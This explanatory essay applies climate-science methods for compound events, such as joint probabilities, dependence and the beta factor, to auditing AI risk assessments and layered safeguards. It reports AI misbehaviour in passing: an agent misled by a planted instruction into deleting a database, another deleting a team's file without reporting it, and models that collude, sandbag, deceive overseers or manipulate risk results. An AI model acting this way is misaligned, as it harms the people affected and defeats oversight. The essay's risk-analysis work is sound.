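# Assessing compound and cascading AI harms with methods from climate extreme research

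## Compound events, cascades and the arithmetic of joint risk

Compound event research, a branch of climate science, studies disasters with more than one cause. A heatwave during a drought, for example, causes larger wildfires and crop failures than either would alone. Over the past two decades, climate researchers have developed ways to define such combinations, estimate how often they occur and describe how they unfold.

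Artificial intelligence raises a similar problem. An AI system has many failure modes, which are distinct ways the system or a safeguard around it can go wrong. Some harms occur only when several of these failures happen in the same case. For example, a model produces a dangerous output, a filter lets it through, and the person who should have checked it does not. An assessor who knows how often each failure happens still does not know how often all three happen together. Climate researchers have faced the same problem, and their solution starts with a definition.

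Climate researchers now define a compound event, as standard, as a "combination of multiple drivers and/or hazards that contributes to societal or environmental risk". A hazard is a phenomenon that can do damage, such as a flood or a late frost, and it need not be extreme. A driver is the weather system that causes the hazard. Modulators are large-scale states of the climate that change where and how often drivers form, such as El Niño, the recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific.

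*The growth in compound weather events research in the decade since SREX* (Brett, White and colleagues, 2024) traces the definition of a compound event from a 2012 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). In 2014, Leonard and colleagues proposed counting only impacts that depend on statistically dependent variables. This excluded cases such as two bouts of heavy rain from unrelated atmospheric processes, which can flood a town as badly as two related ones. The 2018 definition includes such cases again, so two AI failures that coincide by chance also form a compound event. Whether AI failures coincide more often than chance would predict is a separate question that requires measurement.

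### Four types of compound event

*A Typology of Compound Weather and Climate Events* (Zscheischler, Martius and colleagues, 2020) sorts these combinations into four types: preconditioned, multivariate, temporally compounding and spatially compounding. The AI counterparts below are illustrations chosen to match the structure of each type.

In a preconditioned event, an earlier condition makes a later hazard worse. *Towards usable compound event research* (Kornhuber, Bevacqua and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a wildfire that strips a hillside and leaves soil that repels water, which raises the risk of floods and mudslides when intense rain follows. Similarly, a company can make a later attack worse by granting broad permissions to an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own with software tools. The permissions do no damage by themselves. But if an attacker later plants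 a misleading instruction in a document that the agent reads, the agent might delete a database, whereas with narrower permissions it might only produce a faulty summary.

In a multivariate event, several drivers or hazards occur in the same place at the same time. Groningen in the Netherlands nearly flooded in 2012 when heavy rain ran into the inland waterways while high water at the coast kept them from draining for several tidal periods. Ridder, Pitman and colleagues (2020) note in *Global hotspots for the occurrence of compound events* that standard single-variable statistics badly underestimate the probability of such an event. Similarly, when two people review a piece of AI-written code, a fault reaches users only if both miss it.

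A temporally compounding event is a succession of hazards in one region. In conference slides on the typology, Zscheischler and colleagues give the example of Lago Maggiore, on the southern side of the Alps, where repeated heavy rainfall over a few autumn weeks raised the lake until it flooded. Something similar happens when a second AI incident begins during recovery from the first, while the engineers are busy and the company is running on its backup system.

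The fourth type, spatially compounding, covers hazards in several connected places whose effects add up. The same slides trace a worldwide failure of maize harvests to El Niño, which brought drought to South Africa and northeastern Brazil, and both drought and heat to North America. If an AI provider releases a faulty model update that fails at many firms on the same day, the update is, like El Niño, a distant cause shared by all the losses.

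The typology allows for overlap between its types. *Consideration of compound drivers and impacts in the disaster risk reduction cycle* (van den Hurk, White and colleagues, 2023) describes the Portuguese wildfires of October 2017, which burned nearly 200,000 hectares in 24 hours and killed 50 people. Long drought had dried out the vegetation, a passing hurricane drove hot, dry air over the country, and careless burning on farms started the fires. The event was both preconditioned and multivariate. The labels are still useful because they help an assessor decide what to examine, such as earlier conditions for a preconditioned event or neighbouring regions for a spatially compounding one.

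Researchers have studied some types of compound event much more than others. Of the 388 events that Brett and colleagues catalogued from papers published between 2012 and 2022, 71.9% were multivariate, 11.9% temporally compounding, 3.6% spatially compounding and 2.8% preconditioned. Most of the rest fell into mixed categories. Climate science therefore has the most experience with two things going wrong in the same place at the same time, and much less with cases like the faulty update or the over-privileged agent.

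### From single to joint probability

The marginal probability of a failure is its probability taken alone, whatever else happens. The joint probability of two or more named failures is the probability that they happen in the same case. A conditional probability connects the two. For failures A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

Two failures are independent if the occurrence of one does not change the probability of the other, so that P(B given A) equals P(B). Only then can an assessor multiply their marginal probabilities to get the probability that both occur. Otherwise the failures are dependent. The dependence is positive if they occur together more often than the product of their marginal probabilities implies, and negative if they do so less often.

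Even exact marginal probabilities don't determine how often two events happen together. If A and B each happen in 10% of cases, their joint probability can be anywhere from 0%, if they never coincide, to 10%, if they always do. Assuming independence gives 1%, near the bottom of that range. Climate researchers have long used this assumption for convenience. *Global multi-hazard risk assessment in a changing climate* describes combining single-hazard risks as if they were independent as a first step that neglects the order of events and their tendency to occur together. Kornhuber and colleagues consider the assumption increasingly inaccurate as the climate warms.

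Positive dependence can arise in two ways, and both occurred in the summer of 2010. A stationary area of high pressure settled over Russia and brought heat and drought, with fires in forests and peat bogs. It also blocked a zone of low pressure over Pakistan, where rain caused the country's worst flooding for centuries. The two disasters had a common cause, a single condition that makes several failures more likely without any of them causing the others. According to ETH Zurich's release *Concurrent hot and dry summers more common in future* (2017), the drought also reduced Russia's wheat harvest, the government halted exports to Egypt, and wheat prices there rose, which contributed to political instability. This sequence is a cascade, a chain in which one failure causes or worsens the next.

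Two AI reviewers built on the same model may miss the same fault because they share a blind spot, which is a common cause. If the second reviewer instead misses the fault because it checks less carefully after reading the first reviewer's "no faults found", the failure is a cascade. A table of how often both reviewers fail could look identical in the two cases, so telling them apart takes causal models. The remedy for a shared blind spot is to use a different model for one of the reviewers, while the remedy for a cascade is to hide the first review from the second reviewer.

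### Hot and dry summers

Hydrologists and climate researchers often express a probability as a return period, the average time between occurrences. The joint return period is the average time between occurrences of several specified extremes together. For example, if extremely hot summers and extremely dry summers each occur once in ten years on average, each has a marginal probability of 10% a year. If heat and drought were independent, a summer with both would have a probability of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, and a joint return period of 100 years. If every extremely hot summer were also extremely dry, the joint return period would be ten years.

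The true figure lies between these limits. In *Precipitation trends determine future occurrences of compound hot–dry events*, Bevacqua, Zappa and colleagues (2022) estimated it for 1950 to 1980 using seven climate models, each run many times from different starting conditions. Averaged over the world's land, the two extremes coincided in about 3% of warm seasons, or once in 33 years, which is three times as often as if they were independent. They coincided more often because warm seasons with less rain tend to be hotter. The correlation between temperature and precipitation averaged –0.42 over land.

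Return periods for AI systems are often most naturally counted in cases, because a busy system can handle many in a day. A joint failure with a probability of 1% per case occurs once every hundred cases on average, or ten times a day in a system that handles a thousand cases daily.

Two climate scientists at ETH Zurich, Zscheischler and Seneviratne (2017), had earlier done much to establish the hot-dry result in *Dependence of drivers affects risks associated with compound events*. They measured the correlation between temperature and precipitation over the warmest three months of the year, using three sets of observations that go back to 1901. They estimated past and future frequencies from CMIP5, an international collection of climate model simulations, and described the dependence with copulas, functions that join separate marginal distributions into one joint distribution. They then compared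 the resulting frequency of hot and dry summers with the frequency expected if temperature and precipitation were independent. According to the ETH release, the combination was two to four times more frequent than under independence, and up to five times in the American Midwest.

How much such a factor reveals depends on how rare the extremes are. For two one-in-ten-year events, it cannot exceed ten, because independence implies a joint probability of 1% and the actual joint probability can be at most 10%. For rarer extremes the maximum is higher, so assuming independence can cause a larger error. *Emerging hot and dry compound events* (Schmutz et al., 2026) cites earlier work on Europe in which assuming independence underestimated the probability of both variables exceeding their 95th percentiles by a factor of up to 8. Under independence, that combination would occur on average once in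 400 years, but at eight times the probability it would occur once in 50.

Zscheischler and Seneviratne also found that, in model projections, the correlation between summer temperature and precipitation grows stronger if carbon dioxide emissions continue unchecked. Heat and dryness occur together partly because clear skies cause both, and partly through a short cascade in which dry soil has little water left to evaporate, so more of the sun's energy heats the air. When this cascade strengthens, so does the correlation. Observations are consistent with this. Carbon Brief's *Heatwaves driving recent surge in compound drought and heat extremes* reports on a study in which the global area under droughts that began with a heatwave more than doubled between 1980–2001 and 2002–23. The researchers attribute part of the increase to stronger feedbacks between land and atmosphere since the late 1990s.

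An estimate of dependence can therefore become outdated even if the marginal probabilities don't change. If a company replaces two dissimilar AI reviewers with two copies of one model, each reviewer's error rate may stay the same while joint errors become far more common.

Later climate work qualifies the earlier work by showing that joint risk can also rise with little contribution from dependence. Bevacqua and colleagues project that in a world 2 °C warmer than before industrialisation, hot and dry extremes will coincide in about 12% of warm seasons, four times the historical share. Dependence explains hardly any of this increase. They kept the historical thresholds for "hot" and "dry", and by that standard nearly all summers will be hot, so 96% of droughts will be hot too. The joint probability therefore becomes almost the same as the marginal probability of drought, and the results are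 similar even with the correlation set to zero. Sivaraj (2021) reached a compatible result in *Constraining the occurrence probability of compound hot and dry summers* by selecting, from 40 climate models, those with a realistic dependence between temperature and precipitation. Their average projection for this century did not differ significantly from that of the full set.

The two findings are consistent because dependence between the extremes matters most when each is rare. When one becomes nearly certain, the probability of both depends almost entirely on the other. Likewise, if attackers can almost always get past one of two safeguards, the probability that both fail is roughly the failure rate of the other, and modelling their dependence more precisely adds almost nothing.

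### When dependence raises risk and when it lowers it

So far positive dependence has looked like bad news. Whether it is depends on how many failures it takes to do harm. Suppose that a company places two safeguards around a model and that each fails in 10% of cases. The probability that at least one fails follows from a simple rule,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) – P(A and B),

in which the last term removes the double failures that the first two terms count twice. Under independence both safeguards fail in 1% of cases, and at least one fails in 10 + 10 – 1 = 19%. If both fail in 4% of cases, at least one fails in 16%.

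| Relation between the safeguards | Both fail | Exactly one fails | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never fail together | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Independence | 1% | 18% | 19% |
| Positive dependence | 4% | 12% | 16% |
| They always fail together | 10% | 0% | 10% |

In every row, a thousand cases contain two hundred failures. Dependence does not change that total, but it changes how the failures are distributed across the cases. When more failures occur in the same case, more cases have none.

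Positive dependence between failures raises the risk of harm when every safeguard must fail for harm to occur, and lowers it when any single failure is enough. Suppose a filter and a human reviewer examine the same output, and harm occurs only if both fail. The probability of harm is then four times as high in the third row as under independence, because the reviewer fails in 40% of the cases where the filter has failed, instead of 10%. Now suppose an agent has to copy a figure from an invoice and convert it into another currency, and a mistake in either step spoils the payment. If the mistakes tend to fall on the same difficult invoices, 16% of payments go wrong instead of 19%.

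An assessor who wrongly assumes independence understates the first risk by a factor of four but overstates the second by less than a fifth. The difference between the two errors grows when failures are rarer. If each safeguard fails in 1% of cases and half of those failures coincide, the true probability of a double failure is 0.5%, fifty times the 0.01% calculated by assuming independence. The probability of at least one failure is 1.5%, compared with 1.99% under independence.

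The rule for single failures also assumes that two failures in one case do no more damage than one. Climate researchers study hot and dry summers together because their combined impact is out of proportion to their separate impacts. Suppose a single failure causes one unit of loss and a double failure causes ten. Under independence, the average loss per case is 0.18 × 1 + 0.01 × 10, or 0.28 units. If both failures occur in 4% of cases, it is 0.12 × 1 + 0.04 × 10, or 0.52 units. The expected loss nearly doubles even though the share of cases with any failure falls from 19% to 16%.

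The contrast is starker with many systems. Suppose each of a hundred firms loses its AI service on 1% of days. If the outages are independent, at least one firm is down on about 63% of days, but ten or more are almost never down on the same day. If all hundred rely on one provider and fail only when it fails, there are no outages on 99% of days, and every firm is down on the other 1%. A firm could not tell the two cases apart from its own records, because it has the same number of bad days in both. In the second case, it would notice during an outage, when it looked for a competitor to take over its work and found that the others were down too.

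## Checking whether an AI risk assessment assumes independence

An assessor can assume independence without stating it. The assumption usually follows from how the assessor organised the work, so an auditor has to look for it in the arithmetic, the division into chapters and the list of safeguards. It takes three forms: the assessor multiplies probabilities without conditioning one on another, judges each kind of risk separately and never combines them, or credits each safeguard as if the others did not share its weaknesses.

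### Three forms of the assumption

An independence assumption is easiest to find where an assessor multiplies probabilities. Many assessors draw a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a harm and works back through the failures that could produce it. An "and" gate joins failures that must all happen, and the assessor multiplies their probabilities there. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) sketch such a tree for a disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. One gate joins two events, AI producing highly convincing fake media and human overseers failing to detect it. An assessor who multiplies the probability of the first by the rate at which overseers miss fakes in general has assumed that the two are independent. Overseers presumably miss convincing fakes more often than crude ones, so the calculation needs their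 miss rate for convincing fakes.

A risk assessment can also assume that repeated attempts are independent. A simple model of phishing, for example, gives every attack the same chance of success, regardless of what happened before. Touzet and colleagues object that attackers learn from their failures, so the model underestimates the risk of an eventual breach. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one breach in a hundred independent attempts is 63%. If the attackers learn enough from fifty failures to raise their success rate to 3% for the remaining fifty attempts, the probability is 87%.

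An assessment that treats risks separately doesn't multiply their probabilities. A company may study biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control in three chapters, find each risk acceptable and release its model. But a single event can cause several of these harms. For example, thieves who steal a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) get both its biological and cyber capabilities. Three risks of 1% each can mean a 3% chance that one of them happens or a 1% chance that all three do, and an assessor who never combines the chapters can't tell which.

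The third form concerns safeguards. Suppose a company reports that its filter stops 95% of harmful requests, its automated monitor catches 90% and its human reviewers catch 80%. Readers will tend to multiply the three miss rates, even if the company doesn't. But if the company tested each safeguard on a different set of requests, the results don't show whether all three miss the same requests. Safety goals can have a similar gap. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a goal a company might set. A system can meet that goal and still cause a death when two failures coincide.

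### Running the audit

The auditor first writes down the harm and the failures that must coincide for it to happen. In the example of the company with three safeguards, a harmful request succeeds only if the filter, the monitor and the reviewers all fail. Assuming independence would be less worrying if any single failure were enough, as with the agent that converts invoices.

Next, the auditor checks how the company measured each failure rate. If it measured the monitor's rate on requests that had already passed the filter, and the reviewers' rate on requests that had passed both the filter and the monitor, it can multiply the three rates because each later rate is conditional on the earlier failures. If it measured each rate on all harmful requests, multiplying them assumes independence.

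The auditor then works out how much the assumption could matter. The failure rates are 5%, 10% and 20%, so under independence all three safeguards fail in 0.1% of cases. The true figure cannot exceed 5%, the lowest of the three rates, because all three fail only when the filter does, and the filter fails in 5% of cases. If the company accepts anything below 10%, its conclusion holds however dependent the safeguards are. If its limit is 1%, the conclusion depends on the assumption, and the auditor needs evidence that the safeguards fail independently.

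That evidence can be fairly easy to collect. The rate at which all three safeguards fail stays below 1% if the monitor and the reviewers both fail in fewer than 20% of the cases in which the filter has failed, since 5% of 20% is 1%. Under independence they would both fail in 2% of those cases, so the company has a tenfold margin. It can check the margin by collecting a few hundred harmful requests that got past the filter and sending them to the monitor and the reviewers, without having to observe a triple failure in deployment.

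An auditor can treat a safety case in the same way. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Touzet and colleagues report that simple methods of combining confidence in such arguments often rely on a questionable assumption of independence. The size of the resulting error depends on the structure of the argument. If a conclusion needs ten claims to be true and each is 99% certain, assuming independence gives a confidence of about 90%. The true value lies between 90% and 99%, so the assumption is close to the most cautious choice. If either of two arguments is enough to support the conclusion, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong, assuming independence gives a 1% chance that both are wrong. The true chance could be as high as 10%, for example if both arguments rely on the same flawed test.

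### Chains of conditional probabilities

A long product is not in itself a sign of the assumption. For any three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B),

however strongly they depend on one another. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used a chain of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) to estimate the probability that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He gave a probability of 65% that building sufficiently capable, goal-directed systems would become feasible, and 80% that there would then be strong incentives to build them. He put the chance that aligned systems would be much harder to build than misaligned but attractive ones at 40%. The remaining steps were that some deployed systems would seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%), that this would grow into the permanent disempowerment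 of nearly all of humanity (40%), and that such an outcome would be an existential catastrophe (95%). Each percentage assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. Their product is about 5%, an estimate that Carlsmith later raised to more than 10%.

Touzet and colleagues describe a shorter chain, which Wisakanto and colleagues proposed for AI risk assessments in general. It multiplies the probability that a dangerous capability exists by the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and by the probability of harm if someone misuses it. This formula does not assume independence either, but its last factor depends on every safeguard between misuse and harm. If an assessor estimates that factor by multiplying the safeguards' separate failure rates, the estimate assumes that the safeguards fail independently, even though the formula is correct.

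Conditional probabilities are hard to estimate because each step that happens is also evidence about the conditions that affect later steps. Suppose that AI is either hard to control, in which case each of three steps towards disaster has a probability of 50%, or easy to control, in which case each has a probability of 10%. The assessor considers both equally likely, so the first step has a probability of 30%. If it happens, AI is more likely to be hard to control, and the probability of the second step rises to 43%. If the second step also happens, the third has a probability of 48%. The probability of all three is therefore 6.3%. An assessor who doesn't update and uses 30% for every step gets 2.7%, less than half as much.

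The two calculations could look the same in a written assessment, since both could be labeled "given the previous steps". An auditor can ask the estimators how each answer would change if the earlier steps had not happened. If an answer would not change, either that step really is independent of the earlier ones or the estimators ignored the condition. Small errors compound in a long chain. If each of six factors is set 20% too low, their product is only about a quarter of the correct value.

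### What current texts contain

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. Independent experts drafted its chapter on the most advanced models for the European Commission, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text. The chapter refers to interaction several times but gives no method for quantifying it. Its appendix on the nature of systemic risks includes risks that "can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions". The possible sources of risk include models that collude with one another and "interactions with other AI models and/or AI systems".

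The analysis covers one risk at a time. Commitment 3, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, has five elements "for each identified systemic risk", including modelling the risk and estimating it. Only Measure 4.1 covers the risks together. It requires a company to justify why each risk and "the overall systemic risk" are acceptable, but it contains no rule for working out the overall risk. The permitted formats can make this impossible, because a company may express each risk as a score such as "moderate", and such scores cannot be multiplied.

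The chapter similarly does not list overlap between safeguards among the things companies must assess. It requires them to test how well their safeguards work, including under attack, and to consider whether users have circumvented them and whether their effectiveness will change. However, companies must also use "at least state-of-the-art" methods of modelling and estimating risk. If methods that account for dependence become the state of the art, companies will arguably have to use them, even if the text does not change.

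Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, also mentions interactions without quantifying them. The company promises regular reports on catastrophic risks, which will analyse the risk that remains from each threat after safeguards. It also promises "an overall risk assessment" but specifies no method for combining the risks from individual threats.

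Two passages in the policy nevertheless describe dependence quite precisely. In one, Anthropic warns that automated AI research could speed up progress so much that all the other threats it lists develop very quickly. Automated research would then be a common cause of those threats. In the other, Anthropic notes that AI systems might manipulate the results of a risk assessment once they do much of the research behind it. A misaligned model that did this could make several safeguards look sound when none of them was. An auditor could start from both passages, because they identify the conditions on which the separate estimates should depend.

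OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* both rely on thresholds that are each set for a single dangerous capability. Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the 2025 editions along with other companies' frameworks and found that companies tend to judge risks individually, while the combination of risks and the criteria for it "are often absent or left implicit". OpenAI's framework does cover some dependence under other names, including sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly on tests, and the undermining of safeguards. Either could defeat several protections at once. But listing these behaviours as another risk category does not adjust a company's estimates for the other categories.

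The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, surveys evidence and is not a quantitative assessment, so it contains no multiplied probabilities to check for an assumption of independence. It covers misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks in separate parts, and readers need other sources to work out how these risks combine.

Published models of AI-enabled cybercrime go furthest towards quantifying joint events. Ziosi and colleagues describe Murray and colleagues' method, which researchers have applied to nine cyber risk models. The modellers choose a type of attack and break it into a sequence of steps. They estimate how likely each step would be without AI, use test scores to judge how much AI changes that likelihood, and combine the estimates into an overall figure. In earlier work, which Touzet and colleagues summarise, Murray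 showed cybersecurity experts increasingly difficult tasks that a language model could solve. He asked them how likely attackers would be to complete a given step if they had such a model. This correctly makes their estimates conditional on the model's capability.

Whether the combined figure is right depends on what else the steps share. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of criminals who use AI to collect email addresses from small businesses, write malicious software and compose convincing phishing messages. An improvement in the underlying model could make all three steps easier. If the experts are unsure how capable the model is in practice, they are likely to be wrong about the three steps in the same direction. Modellers often account for uncertainty by running a simulation thousands of times with values drawn from the experts' ranges. If they draw each step's value separately,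 they make the same mistake as the assessor who entered 30% three times. An auditor should therefore check whether the simulation lets the values rise and fall together. The nine models also don't specify how different attacks combine, which matters because a single risk may consist of what Ziosi and colleagues call "a family of interacting scenarios".

Touzet and colleagues make the harsher claim that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook dependencies between the probabilities of different events. They cite only one paper for this, in which their co-author Elija Perrier used copulas to model an AI workflow, and they don't count how many studies make the mistake. Their claim is therefore an informed opinion, though it fits the texts above. They recommend that regulators require developers to use methods that account for dependence, and that independent experts audit the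 results.

The review by Ziosi and colleagues helps explain why the gap persists. They classify the failure to capture interdependence in risk models as a lack of scientific or technical consensus, meaning that researchers have not agreed on how to model it, partly because historical data are scarce. They classify the problem of judging total risk as a poor fit with established risk management. Other industries have methods for adding up risks, from weighted sums to calculations that allow for interdependence, but few researchers have examined whether these work for advanced AI. It is hard to measure a privacy violation and a financial loss from a cyberattack on the same scale. It is also unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable.

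The established principle of "globally at least equivalent" lets a company accept an increase in one risk if it achieves an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. This is reasonable when the risks are unrelated, but it can mislead when they are linked. For example, a company might cut the risk of small, scattered cyberattacks and accept a higher risk of weight theft, which would expose every dangerous capability at once. The total estimated risk may stay the same while the chance of several simultaneous disasters grows.

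### How insurers and financial regulators treat correlated losses

Insurers cannot ignore dependence, because they can go bankrupt if too many customers claim at once. Accumulation is their term for the total they would owe if one event led to claims on many policies. An insurer may cap the total value of the houses it covers in one flood plain. Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, requires its members to estimate their losses in a set of imagined disasters.

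An accumulation limit caps an insurer's loss in the worst case, in which every policy exposed to an event produces a claim, so it does not require an estimate of dependence. For AI, an insurer could cap its total cover for customers who rely on the same model provider. The hundred firms that all lose their AI service on the same days would then count as one large exposure rather than a hundred small ones. The insurer would need to know which providers each customer uses, including those it uses indirectly through other companies' software.

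The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related losses from some corporate policies. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of claims at once from an AI provider's mistake.

Financial regulators have also focused on shared suppliers and models. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, warned in a 2024 report on AI that widespread use of the same models and data could make firms' trading more correlated, and that reliance on a few providers could spread a single failure widely. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, and lets supervisors directly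 oversee suppliers that the sector depends on. Such a register contains the information needed for an accumulation limit. An AI risk assessor could similarly list the model, training data and supplier behind each safeguard, and count safeguards that share any of these as one until there is evidence that they fail separately.

### Ten safeguards and seven techniques

Companies that develop AI increasingly rely on defence in depth, a strategy of using several protections so that if one fails, the others still work. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that both OpenAI and Google DeepMind have adopted it. They give the example of ten safeguards that each fail with a probability of 0.1. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail together is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, that probability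 is 0.1, so the other nine safeguards add no protection beyond the first.

To see where real techniques might lie between these extremes, Dung and Mai compared seven AI safety techniques against seven conditions under which a technique might fail, which they call failure modes.

- **Cost:** developers are unwilling or unable to pay for safety, for example through weaker performance.
- **Capability jumps:** AI becomes extremely capable, or improves very suddenly.
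- **Deception:** models start to feign good behaviour early in their development.
- **Collusion:** AI systems that should check one another cooperate against their overseers.
- **Emergent misalignment:** narrow training, for example on insecure computer code, produces bad behaviour in unrelated areas.
- **Hard evaluation:** judging a piece of work is not much easier than producing it.
- **Bad generalisation:** a model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

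| Technique | How it works | Conditions under which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate a model's outputs, and training favours the kind they prefer | Capability jumps, deception, emergent misalignment, hard evaluation, bad generalisation |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | An AI rates the outputs according to written principles | The same five and collusion |
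| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | The same five and collusion |
| AI debate | Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge | Capability jumps, collusion, emergent misalignment, hard evaluation, bad generalisation; cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and alter the internal activity linked to a behaviour | Deception, bad generalisation |
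| Scientist AI | A system explains observations and answers questions but pursues no goals | Cost; capability jumps and collusion unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among weaker AI systems, then uses the results to train a stronger one | Cost, bad generalisation |

The three techniques at the top are cheap and fit easily into companies' existing training methods, but they share nearly all their weaknesses. A company that added AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation to human feedback would have three layers, but by this assessment the two additions would not protect against any of the five conditions that threaten human feedback. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, since bad generalisation is the only condition that clearly threatens both. Dung and Mai therefore recommend more research on combining them, though they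 acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice.

Cost differs from the other conditions because a second technique cannot compensate for it. Representation engineering and Scientist AI share no weaknesses in theory, but if Scientist AI is too expensive for anyone to use, that leaves only representation engineering, with both of its weaknesses.

Dung and Mai filled in the grid by reasoning from published research and ran no experiments. They describe the analysis as "highly exploratory and uncertain". Their table and text are also inconsistent in places. For example, they write in the text that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but mark it in the table as prone to neither.

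Even a perfect grid would not give a joint probability. An assessor would also need to know how likely each condition is and how often each technique fails when it holds. Suppose that a condition such as early deception has a probability of 10%, and that each of ten techniques fails 90% of the time when it holds and about 1% of the time when it doesn't. Each technique then has an overall failure probability of about 0.1, as in the original illustration. Suppose also that the techniques fail independently of one another both when the condition holds and when it doesn't. All ten then fail together with a probability of about 3.5%, almost all of which comes from the case where the shared condition holds. That is roughly 350 million times the figure under full independence.

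This is why Dung and Mai argue that an unreliable technique with unusual weaknesses can be more useful than a reliable one with familiar weaknesses. Suppose a company has a safeguard that fails in 10% of cases and can add one of two others. The first fails in only 5% of cases, but the existing safeguard also fails in four-fifths of those, so both would fail in 4% of all cases. The second fails in 20% of cases, but independently of the existing safeguard, so both would fail in only 2%. Adding the second therefore gives more protection, even though it is less reliable on its own.

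### The beta factor

Nuclear engineers have dealt with shared failures for decades. A power station may have several emergency generators in case one fails, but a flood or a maintenance error can disable them all. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, a tsunami disabled most of the backup generators. To allow for such events without listing every possible cause, engineers use the beta factor, the share of a component's failures whose cause also disables all its backups.

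If each of *n* layers fails with probability *p*, and a share β of those failures is common to all layers, the probability that every layer fails is approximately

βp + ((1 – β)p)ⁿ.

The first term is the probability of a shared failure. The second is the probability that all layers fail separately, and it shrinks quickly as the assessor adds layers. With *p* = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the results are as follows.

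| Number of layers | All fail, under independence | All fail, if one tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.00% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.00% |

No number of such layers can bring the risk below 1%, because the shared failures alone contribute 0.1 × 0.1. Layers added after the third reduce the risk very little. Halving the shared part to one twentieth halves the minimum to 0.5%. A company with three safeguards built on one model would therefore reduce its risk more by rebuilding one of them on a different foundation than by adding a fourth of the same kind.

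The formula is deliberately simplified. It assumes that a shared cause disables every layer, whereas a real one might disable three out of ten. It can therefore overestimate the risk when there are many layers, and engineers have developed more detailed models in which a shared cause affects only some components. The simple version is often enough for an audit. An assessor can recalculate a claimed risk with β at 1%, 10% and 50% and check whether the conclusion still holds.

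The value of β is much harder to establish for AI safeguards than for generators, whose operators have long kept records of failures. Experiments have found that different language models often make the same mistakes, so an assessor has little reason to set β at zero. Attackers, unlike floods, also search for weaknesses that several safeguards share, and an attacker who finds a prompt that defeats every layer will use it again and pass it on. A β measured in ordinary use may therefore be far too low for a system under attack.

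## Defining the joint event and collecting enough data

To measure β instead of guessing it, an assessor needs records of which safeguards failed in which cases. Before collecting them, the assessor has to decide which harm to study, what counts as one case, and how bad an outcome must be to count as a failure. These choices can greatly change the joint probabilities calculated from the same logs.

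### Working back from the harm

*Guidelines for Studying Diverse Types of Compound Weather and Climate Events* (Bevacqua et al., 2021) recommends first choosing a single measure of impact, such as a river's water level or a country's wheat harvest, and then looking for the weather that preceded its bad years. This keeps the analysis on combinations of weather that do harm. Starting with the weather could produce a list of hundreds of combinations, most of them harmless.

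They applied this to vegetation in the northern mid-latitudes, using satellite measurements of summer leaf area from 1981 to 2018. On cropland, the worst 5% of summers tended to be hot and dry, but they also followed unusual spring weather. A sunny spring speeds up evaporation and growth, and both dry out the soil. In the researchers' statistical model, a very dry summer after a normal spring had a 10% chance of extremely poor leaf growth. The chance rose to 30% after an exceptionally sunny spring, and to 50% if the summer was also very hot. Including spring weather did not improve the predictions for forests. A researcher who had defined the event in advance as a hot, dry summer would have missed the role of spring on cropland.

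The choice of harm also determines which AI failures have to coincide. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. If the harm is that the other team loses an afternoon, the deletion alone is enough to cause it. Permanent loss of the file would take both the deletion and the missing report, because nobody would know to restore the file before the backup expired.

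Bevacqua's guidelines also recommend drawing a causal diagram, with an arrow from each condition to whatever it affects, so that experts from different fields can discuss the same diagram. They warn that comparing bad years with normal ones shows what tends to come before a harm, which may not be what causes it. Where no data on impacts exist, experts have to choose a substitute. AI assessors will often need one, because the worst harms they study have not happened. For the theft of a model's weights, a substitute might be a test in which an agent obtains the password to the storage system and no monitor raises an alert.

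### Units, time windows and thresholds

Each row of the assessor's records describes one unit of observation, such as a prompt, an agent's run at a task, a day of deployment or a whole firm. The right unit is the one within which failures have to coincide to do harm. Suppose a company receives a thousand harmful requests a day, and its filter and its human reviewer each miss 1% of them, but never the same ones. Their joint failure rate is zero if the assessor counts requests, but close to 100% if the assessor counts days, because each of them misses something nearly every day. A harmful request succeeds only if both miss it, so the assessor should count requests. Days or hours make more sense for an outage at an AI provider and a fault in the customer's backup system, which do harm if they overlap in time.

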